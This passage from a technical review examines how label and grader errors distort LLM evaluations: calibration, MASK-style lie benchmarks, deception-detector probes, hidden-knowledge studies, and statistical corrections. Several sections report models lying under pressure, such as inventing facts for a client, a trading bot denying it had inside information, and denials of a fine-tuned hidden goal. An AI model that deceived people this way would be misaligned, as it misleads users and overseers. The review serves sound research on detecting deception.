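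The main claim is better supported. On TriviaQA, where the labels are more reliable, directly stated confidence had a lower ECE than the sampling estimate for all five models. The benefit of asking for several guesses is harder to judge. It was large on SciQ and TruthfulQA, but on TriviaQA it was small for GPT-3.5 and absent for GPT-4. If asking for several guesses makes models state lower confidence, strict labels would make it look better calibrated even without any real improvement. The prompt could also be correcting real overconfidence on the harder datasets.

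### Studies that rechecked the answers

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 TriviaQA questions each and checked by hand every answer that string matching had marked wrong. Four of DeepSeek's 14 rejected answers and three of Sonnet's 12 were correct. After the researchers fixed these labels and dropped one disputed question, about the origin of French fries, measured accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Sonnet.

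These changes are large compared with the models' calibration errors. After the corrections, DeepSeek's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.029 and Sonnet's had an ECE of 0.048. Meyer and colleagues say the corrections improved apparent calibration substantially, but they publish only the corrected ECEs, which are imprecise because there were so few questions. They also didn't recheck the answers marked correct, so any wrong answers among them still count as correct.

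The researchers found more label errors in longer text. Sonnet 5 compared 100 biographical claims with Wikipedia articles and marked 20 as contradicted. After checking these 20 by hand, they changed 15 to "supported" or "insufficient evidence". Without that check, true claims stated with high confidence could have counted as evidence of overconfidence.

A much larger revision involved *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very difficult questions on which every model tested was poorly calibrated. The original study used o3-mini to compare answers with the references. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues had experts check all 2,500 questions and answers. They approved 668 items, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the other 689. The table shows calibration error before and after the revision, on a 100-point scale. This measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy,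 so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE.

| Model | Full set | Items with a revised question or answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 → 36 | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 → 32 | 59 → 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 → 49 | 74 → 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56 → 46 | 70 → 28 |
| Grok 4.1 | 73 → 63 | 83 → 47 |

The models remain poorly calibrated after the revision, as originally found, but faulty items had exaggerated the problem. It is uncertain by how much. Zhai and colleagues changed some questions as well as answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relabelling. They also used answers from leading models to help find and repair errors, which could have made the new reference answers agree with the models too often. On the other hand, some of the unsettled items may still be faulty.

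Checking a sample takes less work than relabelling everything. For *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), two people and GPT-5.5 rechecked GPT-4o's judgments on a sample of 200 examples from four datasets. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among labellers and corrects for chance, was 0.814 for correctness. This suggests that the labels were fairly good, but it doesn't show whether errors were more common at some confidence levels than at others.

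## Labels of lying and of hidden knowledge

A correctness label compares an answer with the facts, or at least with a reference. A lie label compares it with what the model believes. The two can come apart in both directions:

| Model's belief about who wrote *Hamlet* | Model's answer | Correctness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | Shakespeare | correct | honest |
| Shakespeare | Marlowe | incorrect | lie |
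| Marlowe | Marlowe | incorrect | honest |
| Marlowe | Shakespeare | correct | lie |

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model makes to get someone to accept it as true. They complain that developers have presented truthfulness scores as evidence of honesty, even though a model can score higher just by knowing more.

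### TruthfulQA's judge

TruthfulQA labels answers for truth, not honesty. To avoid paying people to label every answer, *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to predict human labels of truthfulness. It matched those labels on 90–96% of validation answers. It also matched them on 90% of answers from UnifiedQA, a model family missing from its training data, and on 89.5% of answers written by people. But people answered truthfully much more often than the models did, so a judge that accepted every human-written answer would also have scored well on that last set.

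Later studies, including those by Tian and colleagues and by Fujikawa and Sato, have used general-purpose models with a grading prompt instead.

### How two readings compound

A lie label usually requires two automated readings, one of the statement and one of a belief elicited separately. Suppose both have only two possible values, such as yes and no, and the grader misreads each one 5% of the time, independently. An honest case looks like a lie if the grader misreads exactly one of the two, which happens with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%. If it misreads both, the readings still agree and the case is correctly labeled honest.

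For 1,000 cases of which 100 are lies, the expected counts are:

| | Labelled "honest" | Labelled "lie" |
|---|---|---|
| Really honest | 814.5 | 85.5 |
| Really a lie | 9.5 | 90.5 |

Only 51% of the "lie" labels are correct, and the model appears to lie in 17.6% of cases when it actually lies in 10%. The attenuation factor is 0.50, meaning that the label errors halve a lie detector's measured margin over chance, so a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of 0.70.

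Eliciting the belief three times and dropping every case in which the three readings disagree cuts the share of honest cases labelled as lies from 9.5% to 4.3%, but it also removes about 14% of the cases. About 68% of the "lie" labels are then right. Nearly all the remaining errors come from misreading the statement, which is still read only once. The improvement will be smaller with real graders, because a grader that misreads a phrase once will probably misread it again.

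### MASK step by step

MASK has 1,500 examples and works as follows:

1. Each example turns on one proposition with a value to fill in, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.
2. A pressure prompt written by a person gives the model a reason to misstate the value, without telling it to lie.
3. Neutral prompts ask the model for the value three times. Yes-or-no propositions also get two indirect questions about related details. One group of examples skips this step because the system prompt already states the facts.
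4. An LLM grader reads each response and records which value it commits to. "Some people say" doesn't count as a commitment.
5. A program compares the value under pressure with the value from the neutral prompts.

Ren and colleagues split the last two steps because a grader that compared the two texts directly proved unreliable.

If the neutral answers conflict, the model has "no belief" on that proposition, and the case can't count as a lie. Evasive answers don't count as lies either. Both kinds of case still count toward the honesty score, which is the percentage of all cases that aren't lies. Llama 3.2 1B lied in 13.1% of cases and was openly honest in only 13.9%, so it scores 86.9. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was openly honest in 47.6% but scores lower, at 73.4.

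This affects one of the paper's main findings, that models trained with more compute are more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Small models often have no consistent belief to contradict. The link between compute and dishonesty weakened when Ren and colleagues left out the "no belief" cases, and it disappeared under a stricter score that counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten runs.

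The researchers checked the grader against 150 hand-labelled examples and found 86.4% agreement on the final result. Since 86.4% of 150 isn't a whole number, a few examples were probably dropped. They don't report kappa, separate false-positive and false-negative rates for lies, or agreement between two human labellers. If about 14% of the labels are wrong for every model, grading errors could easily explain the gap between GPT-4o, which lied in 44.5% of cases, and GPT-4.5 Preview, at 43.5%. Even if every error favoured Claude, they could not explain the gap between Grok 2, at 63.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 26.6%.

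In a second check, GPT-4o was asked after answering to step out of its role and report whether it had told the truth. Its reports matched the labels in 83.6% of the clearly honest or dishonest cases. About 67% of those cases were lies, so always reporting a lie would have matched the labels about 67% of the time.

### Lies outside the chosen proposition

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compared MASK's labels with those of an LLM that read the whole transcript and judged whether the model had lied. Agreement was low, even when the transcript contained all the relevant facts.

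In one example from Smith and colleagues, a model answers questions for a church that has rodents, and the proposition being tested is that the staff know about them. The model admits that they do, but invents a pest control company and claims that the animals stay well away from the sanctuary. MASK labels the response "honest" because the label covers only the proposition, which the model answered truthfully. When Smith and colleagues read such cases themselves, they often agreed with the LLM rather than with MASK's label.

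They consider this a minor problem for comparing how often different models lie, which is MASK's purpose. It is more serious for testing a detector, because flagging the invented company would count as a false alarm. Treating the LLM's verdicts as the truth would create another problem, because an LLM monitor that worked the same way would score perfectly by definition.

### Doubts about the belief itself

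Even a grader that reads every answer correctly can compare a statement with the wrong belief. In another MASK example, a model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, then assured the President that all was well. This would count as a lie under MASK. Smith and colleagues doubt that it is one, because the model seems to be writing fiction. When they told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, it almost always dropped the assigned identity.

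Smith and colleagues got a different result when the system prompt described Gemini as Qwen, another company's model. Gemini continued to identify as Qwen under normal questioning and stopped only when given strong evidence or contrived prompts. They suspect that the prompt had changed what the model believed. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer and should not be compared with the belief elicited without that prompt.

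Ren and colleagues tried to prevent both problems by leaving out obvious fiction and any prompt that claims to offer new evidence. But when Smith and colleagues asked Google models about plausibility, most of the models rated most groups of MASK prompts as less plausible than system prompts from real users. The question itself may have lowered the ratings, so they are only weak evidence that the models treated the scenarios as fiction while answering. More runs or a better grader wouldn't resolve this doubt, because it applies to every answer given under the same prompt.

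### Labels in deception-detector studies

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) labels "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. It accepts three kinds of evidence that the model believes a fact, each with its own sources of error: the transcript contains clear evidence for the fact, the model states the fact once it is no longer under pressure to say otherwise, or the model must have learned the fact in training.

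Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested probes on a model acting as a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. The transcript contains the tip, so a labeller only has to judge the reply. If the labeller misreads 5% of replies and makes no other errors, 68% of the "lie" labels in the 1,000-case example would be right, instead of 51%. Smith and colleagues object that the model may treat the bot as a character it has been told to play.

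The choice of honest examples matters too. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression was the best of these probes at separating deceptive responses from transcripts unrelated to deception. Unrelated transcripts are easy to label, but a probe might distinguish them from deceptive responses by subject rather than by honesty.

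Hollinsworth and colleagues' FIBS dataset also relies on evidence in the transcript. Much of the dataset comes from adding a question to an existing conversation, such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a yes or a no. The label of the original answer determines whether that reply counts as false, so an error in the original label can carry over to the reply's label.

After filtering the 163,016 transcripts with LLM graders, the researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong (95% interval 0.57% to 0.99%). They checked the labels against Claude Fable 5's judgments rather than people's, so the estimate misses any mistakes that the filters and Claude share. A low rate is still plausible, because these labels don't require separately determining what the model believes.

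*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie much as Hollinsworth and colleagues define a knowing falsehood. Smith and colleagues describe an early version of one of its datasets, which contained multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology with an added claim that a correct answer would help someone cause harm. An answer was labelled "deceptive" if the model chose the wrong letter with the claim present but answered correctly without it.

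A multiple-choice letter is hard to misread, but a model that is guessing can be mislabeled as lying. A model that picks at random among four options has a 1/4 chance of being right without pressure and a 3/4 chance of being wrong under it, so it would be labeled as lying on about 19% of questions. Requiring three correct answers without pressure would reduce this to about 1%.

Smith and colleagues found another problem when they tested Gemma 3 27B on the questions. The model often gave the wrong answer letter and then told the user that it was deliberately being unhelpful, which does not seem like an attempt to deceive. Kretschmar and colleagues have since revised the dataset.

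**Beliefs from training.** Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested two fine-tuned models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one of them has it, so whether a denial is a lie depends on which model wrote it, and the text alone is not enough to label it. A probe trained on FIBS separated the two models' denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

That score is some evidence that the labels are good, because errors unrelated to the probe's scores would have lowered it. But Smith and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a fact into a model doesn't guarantee that the model believes it. Researchers have to check for that belief as they would for any other, and asking the model won't confirm it if the model was trained to hide it.

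Labels can also come from a model's written reasoning when it states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models but point out that deception that the reasoning doesn't reveal would then count as honest. This would inflate the scores of detectors that read the reasoning, since every labelled case of deception would contain the words they look for.

In their agent tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues label actions instead of statements. Claude Haiku 5.5 finds the first step that serves a hidden task, and that step and every later one count as positive. If it places the first step five steps too early, five labels are wrong. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks, against 0.977 for the best text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. With a gap that small, a few such errors could matter if they favour one method.

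### Hidden knowledge or rejected answers?

Some researchers claim that a model's internal states can favour the right answer while its output is wrong. This hidden knowledge differs from lying because nothing pushes the model to say something false. The claim depends on correctness labels, and a grader that rejects correct answers could produce the same pattern.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each question and let a probe trained to detect errors choose one. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions. One such group contained questions to which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time and a correct answer at least once.

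But the frequent answer might be correct and worded in a way the grader marks wrong, while the rare one is worded as in the reference. A probe trained on that grader's labels could learn to score the accepted wording higher, and its selection of the rare answer would then look like hidden knowledge. This is a reasonable worry because Orgad and colleagues labelled all but one of their datasets with automatic heuristics.

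Their published examples don't fit this explanation:

| Question (shortened) | Frequent answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh town made a World Heritage Site in 2000 | Caerleon (29 times) | Blaenavon (1) |
| Film star known for extravagant hats | Betty Grable (27) | Carmen Miranda (1) |
| French Canadian who became prime minister in 1968 | Jean Chrétien (21) | Pierre Elliott Trudeau (4) |
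| Novel with the sequel *Men Against the Sea* | Robinson Crusoe (18) | Mutiny on the Bounty (2) |
| UK Monopoly property south of the Thames | Coventry Street (17) | Old Kent Road (3) |

These are different people, places and books, not different wordings of the same answer. But the researchers picked the examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often the labels were wrong. The large gains are also partly due to how the groups were defined. Where one wrong answer makes up at least half the sample, choosing the most common answer always fails, so any method that sometimes chooses differently can only do better.

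In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful test with roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models and added the reference answer if it was missing. For each question they calculated K, the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which a score ranks the correct answer higher. For every model and type of question, a probe of the model's internal states had a higher K than any score based on output probabilities. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

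Their grader accepted exact matches and sent everything else to Qwen2.5 14B. The researchers checked 1,080 of Qwen's verdicts by hand and used them to estimate how the grader compares with exact match alone:

| Type of question | Correct answers accepted by exact match | Correct answers accepted by the full grader | Accepted answers that are correct (full grader) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 19.5% | 100% | 96.4% |
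| Author | 35.0% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Manufacturer | 18.6% | 100% | 90.8% |
| Record label | 39.6% | 100% | 100% |

The worry about rejected answers would have been justified under exact match. For the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, the reference answer is "Volvo Buses". Gemma never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts, but it did produce "Volvo". The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, so exact match would have counted this as a fact that the model knows perfectly but never states. The full grader avoided this by accepting "Volvo".

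The 100% figures are less certain than they look because they rest on a check of 540 rejected answers. None of those was correct, but that is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.6%. The grader rejected more than 311,000 answers about spouses. At that upper limit, it would have rejected about 1,700 correct answers and accepted an estimated 3,400, so it might have accepted only two thirds of the correct answers.

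Errors of this size probably don't explain the average gap. The best output-based score was always the model's probability of labeling an answer true when prompted, and missed rewordings should hurt that score about as much as they hurt the probe.

A more striking result is also more sensitive to label errors. In 9% of the questions, the model never generated a correct answer, yet the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one. Wrongly rejecting a single reworded correct answer among 1,000 samples is enough to create such a case. Gekhman and colleagues note that one wrong label can flip this all-or-nothing score, so they use K as their main measure.

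Another possibility is that the probe learned to favour names written the way the dataset writes them, since all its correct training examples matched the reference word for word, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature. This would raise its scores for the added reference answers. Adding reference answers from other questions as decoys would test this. If the probe also ranked those highly, it would be responding to the wording rather than to knowledge of the fact.

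## Measuring grader error, correcting for it and reporting it

To measure how often a grader is wrong, researchers need an audit sample, a set of answers labelled by both people and the grader. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the strict and lenient error. Researchers can also use the human labels to correct an accuracy figure or to replace the grader's labels when computing an AUROC.

### Drawing an audit sample

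The simplest design is to draw a random sample of each model's answers to each dataset. The error rates in the sample then estimate the rates in the full set. But people spend most of their time on easy answers that any grader would label correctly.

Evaluators can find errors with fewer human labels if they run several graders first and label a larger share of the answers on which the graders disagree. Feng and colleagues did this with their 998 EVOUNA answers. FactForm disagreed with at least one of three other LLM graders on 167 answers. People labelled all 167, plus 233 drawn at random from the other 831. Each of the 233 therefore has a weight of 831/233 = 3.57, and each of the 167 has a weight of 1.

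These weights can change the result a lot. Suppose a grader made 50 errors among the 167 answers and 7 among the 233. Its unweighted error rate would be 57/400, or 14.3%, and its weighted rate would be (50 + 7 × 3.57)/998, or 7.5%.

People need to check the 233 answers because graders can agree on a wrong label. Even if people had found no errors in them, the error rate among the 831 answers could still be as high as about 1.3%, or 11 answers.

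Seo and colleagues looked for wrong labels in fact-checking datasets, but people inspected only 344 of the 1,749 examples. These were chosen because an LLM's verdict conflicted with the stored label and the LLM's reasoning passed three automated checks. Nobody inspected the other 1,405, so the 6.7% they found mislabelled is a minimum.

*The Illusion of Progress* reports human labels for 200 of Mistral's answers to Natural Questions. The researchers chose them to give a balanced representation of cases where ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini conflicted. They report an "agreement" with people of 0.142 for ROUGE-L and 0.723 for GPT-4o-mini. These can't be percentages, because they don't fit the precision and recall in the same table. All the published figures do fit the following counts, if "agreement" means kappa:

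| | ROUGE-L accepts | ROUGE-L rejects | GPT-4o-mini accepts | GPT-4o-mini rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (130) | 30 | 100 | 106 | 24 |
| Incorrect answers (70) | 3 | 67 | 3 | 67 |

By these counts, ROUGE-L agreed with people on 97 of the 200 answers, or 48.5%. Neither that figure nor the kappa of 0.142 estimates agreement on the full dataset. ROUGE-L accepted 16.5% of the sample but 7.8% of all Mistral's answers, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 54.5% of the sample but 39.0% of the full set. To reweight the results to match the full set, a reader would need to know how many answers of each kind it contained.

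### How many answers to label

If a grader is wrong on 8% of 200 answers, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate extends about 4 points either way, because 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92/200) = 0.038. Halving that margin takes four times as many answers.

Strict errors can occur only on correct answers and lenient errors only on incorrect ones, so a sample of 200 answers may include too few of one kind to estimate its error rate well. If a model is right 90% of the time, a random sample of 200 has about 20 incorrect answers. One lenient error among those 20 gives an estimated rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 25%.

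Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how to divide a fixed number of human labels between the two classes. If p is the share of answers the grader accepts, the interval for corrected accuracy is shortest when roughly

incorrect answers / correct answers = (1/p − 1) × √(lenient error / strict error).

In the earlier example, the model is right 60% of the time, and the grader has a strict error of 20% and a lenient error of 3%. The grader accepts 49.2% of the answers, so the ratio is 0.40. The best split of 200 labels is about 143 correct answers and 57 incorrect ones. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten answers of each kind to get first estimates of the error rates.

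Researchers don't know which answers are correct until people label them. They can oversample the answers the grader accepted or those it rejected, but they then have to weight the results as described above.

### Errors in the human labels

Human labels contain errors too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) rechecked labels in two datasets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. The original annotators had marked whether each article supported its summary. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same summaries, and a conflict was any case where either model disagreed with the dataset's label. Two of the researchers reviewed all 41 conflicts among the 235 QAGS-C summaries and the first 100 of the 242 conflicts in SummEval.

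When both models disagreed with the stored label, the review supported the models in 15 of 21 QAGS-C cases and 55 of 63 SummEval cases. The published percentages imply that 22 of QAGS-C's 235 labels (9.4%) changed.

That figure is a weak estimate of how often the original annotators were wrong. The reviewers saw the models' explanations before deciding, which may have swayed them. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote settled the case, and the two models had two of the five votes. The reviewers also used their own definitions of hallucination. On the other hand, nobody rechecked summaries where the models' labels matched the stored label, so shared errors remained uncorrected. Even after seeing the same explanations, the two reviewers agreed on only 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval ones.

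Human errors can make a grader look better or worse than it is. Suppose a grader mislabels 8% of answers and the annotators checking it mislabel 4%, independently. They will disagree on 0.08 × 0.96 + 0.92 × 0.04 = 11.4% of the answers, which overstates the grader's error rate. But if the annotators follow the same reference answers as the grader, as EVOUNA's did, the audit can't catch errors caused by a faulty reference, and the grader looks better than it is.

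For this reason, annotators who label factual correctness should look up the facts without seeing the reference or the grader's label, as Feng and colleagues' annotators did. Annotators who label faithfulness to the reference do need to see it.

A second annotator should independently label at least part of the sample. Valjakka and colleagues had 300 answers labelled twice, and the interval around their kappa was still fairly wide. Annotators also need a way to mark answers that can't be settled. In the audit by Feng and colleagues, 16 of the 400 answers ended up classed as abstentions or as undeterminable.

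### Correcting measured accuracy

Once an audit has given the strict error s and the lenient error l, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests recovers the true accuracy:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − l) / (1 − s − l).

With s = 0.20, l = 0.03 and a measured accuracy of 49.2%, the formula gives a corrected accuracy of 0.462/0.77 = 60%. Researchers can also correct a calibration curve by applying the formula at each confidence level, but only if the error rates are the same at every level.

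The denominator, 1 − s − l, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rate. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the estimated rates, so the interval has to reflect uncertainty from both the audit and the test set.

**Prediction-powered inference** (PPI) corrects the average instead of estimating the two error rates. In its basic form,

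estimate = grader's accuracy on the unaudited answers + (human accuracy − grader's accuracy) on the audit sample.

Suppose the grader accepts 49.2% of 1,000 unaudited answers. In a random audit of 200 answers from the same set, it accepts 98 and people accept 120. The grader's acceptance rate is 11 points too low on the audit sample, so the corrected estimate is 49.2 + 11 = 60.2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in this setting, the corrected estimate is unbiased even if the grader is poor.

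A poor grader can still make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which multiplies all the grader's labels by a weight λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives basic PPI. With the best λ, PPI is at least as precise as using the human labels alone.

The published variance formulas give these margins for the example, with 200 audited answers and 1,000 others:

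| Method | 95% margin, points either way |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 7.1 |
| PPI, λ = 1 | 5.7 |
| PPI, best λ (0.62) | 4.9 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is slightly less precise here than the 200 human labels alone. But it still works when the audit sample and the test set have different shares of correct answers, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. Lee and colleagues prefer it for that reason, and show that PPI becomes biased when the shares differ. If researchers draw the audit sample at random from the answers they are evaluating, PPI doesn't have this bias and is the better choice.

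### How much human labelling a grader can save

With the best weight, the 200 human labels in the example give an estimate about as precise as 380 would without a grader. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this gain has a limit. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's labels and the true ones, no unbiased method can multiply the effective number of human labels by more than 1/(1 − ρ²), however many answers the grader labels.

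They also prove that this factor is at most 2 if the grader's verdicts are correct no more often than the evaluated model's answers. In their experiments on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, it stayed below 2 except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

The limit of 2 need not apply when judging is much easier than answering, as it usually is when the grader compares an answer with a reference. But the saving shrinks as the evaluated model improves. The earlier figures are enough to calculate ρ², which equals J times the attenuation factor. With GPT-5.4's error rates under the correctness prompt (15% strict, 12% lenient), the saving is a factor of about 2.1 for a model that is right 55% of the time and 1.4 for one that is right 90% of the time.

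Lee and colleagues compared seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses. None was accurate enough to make a Rogan–Gladen estimate more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a small bias either. Dorner and colleagues point out that a grader with 95% agreement can overstate or understate a model's accuracy by up to 5 points. If it errs in opposite directions for two models, it can reverse their ranking even when their true accuracies differ by almost 10 points.

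### One audit for several models

Reusing one model's audit for another saves labelling but assumes that the grader has the same error rates on both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption with answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in points, with Mistral Large as the grader. The last two rows use the same total number of human labels.

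| Estimate | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw grader labels | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared audit | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate audits | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI, separate audits | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

In biology, the shared correction turned a small lead for Gemma into a large deficit, with an interval that excluded the true difference. The grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones. PPI gave the correct direction but overestimated the lead.

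This grader was unusually poor. In the earlier comparison of seven graders, GPT-5.4 had a J of about 0.73 under the correctness prompt, and corrections are much more stable at that level. But even with a better grader, an audit too small to detect a difference between models doesn't justify treating their error rates as equal. In the maths results, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead that it didn't have.

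### Correcting a detector's AUROC

Researchers can also solve the attenuation formula for the true AUROC:

true AUROC = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) / attenuation factor.

In the running example, the factor is 0.739, so a measured AUROC of 0.759 becomes 0.85 after correction. With an audit of 200, uncertainty in the factor alone means the corrected AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.81 to 0.90.

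The larger problem is that the formula holds only if the grader's errors are unrelated to the detector's scores. Researchers can test this in the audit sample, separately for each detector:

1. Take only the answers that people labelled correct.
2. Split them into those the grader accepted and those it rejected.
3. Calculate how often the detector scores a random rejected answer as more suspect than a random accepted one, counting ties as half.
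4. Do the same for the incorrect answers, comparing those the grader rejected with those it accepted.

If the errors are unrelated to the scores, both results should be near 0.5. In the earlier example, the detector flagged long answers and the grader wrongly rejected 40% of the long correct ones. An audit of 200 answers would contain about 24 rejected correct answers, all long, and 96 accepted ones, of which 36 are long. The test gives 0.81. With groups of this size, chance alone would rarely move the result more than about 0.13 from 0.5.

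A result near 0.5 is weaker evidence, because a small audit can miss a moderate link. The test on incorrect answers is often almost useless, since a grader that wrongly accepts 3% of incorrect answers makes only two or three such errors in 80. Papers should therefore give the value and its interval instead of just reporting a null result.

A safer method is to calculate AUROC from the human labels alone. If the sample is weighted, each pair of one incorrect and one correct answer counts in proportion to the product of their weights. Feng and colleagues used this weighting to compare graders, and it works equally well for detectors.

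Using human labels directly may lose little precision. In the running example, 200 random human labels give an AUROC of 0.85 with a margin of about 0.06. Inverting the formula with 1,000 grader labels gives roughly the same margin, once it includes the uncertainty in the factor and in the measured AUROC. The direct method also doesn't require an independence assumption. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* also cites Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), which extends PPI to the evaluation of binary classifiers and may help researchers who want to combine human and grader labels.

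Oversampling disagreements is less suitable for ranking detectors than for measuring grader error. With the weights Feng and colleagues used, 400 labels estimate a quantity unrelated to whether graders disagree about as precisely as 318 random ones would. A study meant mainly to rank detectors should probably draw its audit sample at random.

### Averaging over several graders

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging a detector's AUROC over several LLM graders. This reduces random variation but not the errors that all the graders share.

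Shared errors also limit how much adding graders improves the average. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), so the ten judges carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this number above about 4.8 (1/0.21). The correlation was even higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

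In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a stronger effect in a study of whether panels of models can reproduce patterns of human disagreement. The nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.4 independent ones, and the best single judge did better than the panel.

A second grader is still a useful check, because the ranking isn't secure if two detectors swap places under it. Even if the order holds, both graders may have the same bias. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes, and an audit sample can serve this purpose.

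### Official guidance and current practice

According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations either treat an LLM grader's labels as correct or try to improve them informally, for instance by combining several prompts. Lee and colleagues add that typical evaluations give no interval for the score. Detector papers that check their labels often use 100 to 120 answers and report only overall agreement.

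Official guidance has started to address this. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, asked for comments on a draft guide by March 31, 2026, and described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft and is meant for outside evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

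The document recommends validating automated scores "against human judgements on a representative sample" and checking the grader for bias. It also recommends that evaluators record each change they make while refining a protocol. For the human validation, it doesn't set a sample size or recommend separating strict errors from lenient ones. Tests of how models tend to behave are outside its scope, which probably excludes benchmarks of lying such as MASK.

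The guidance also advises using the same grader for all models, so that differences in scores come from the answers rather than the grading. This is sensible but not sufficient. In Fiedler's biology test, the same grader judged both models and made far more errors on one model's answers than on the other's.

### A reporting standard

The table lists what a study with automatic labels should report. The last column names authors who recommend the item or something close to it. Items marked with a dash have no such source and are proposed here because of the problems described earlier.

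| What to report | Reason | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|
| Target criterion | The criterion in the prompt moved GPT-5.4's strict error between 15% and 76% | Valjakka and colleagues |
| Grader version, full prompt and any cut-off | Each can change the labels, and a provider may withdraw a model | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, for changes to the protocol |
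| Source of the alias list | Short lists cause more strict errors | – |
| Treatment of refusals, with their number | Counting them as incorrect or leaving them out changes which detectors do well | – |
| Strict and lenient error for each model and dataset, with intervals | Error rates differ between models, and overall agreement hides their direction | Fiedler |
| Human agreement, and what the annotators saw | The human labels limit how well an audit can measure the grader | – |
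| Test for score-dependent error, for each detector | Such errors can reverse a ranking | – |
| Rankings under a second grader | A close ranking may depend on the grader | Ielanskyi and colleagues, who average over several |
| AUROC of answer length alone | A high value suggests that the labels may depend on length | – |
| Whether the results are corrected, how, and what the intervals cover | A reader can't otherwise tell a raw score from an estimate of the true one | Fiedler |
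| Released answers, labels and detector scores | Others can relabel the answers when better graders or references appear | – |

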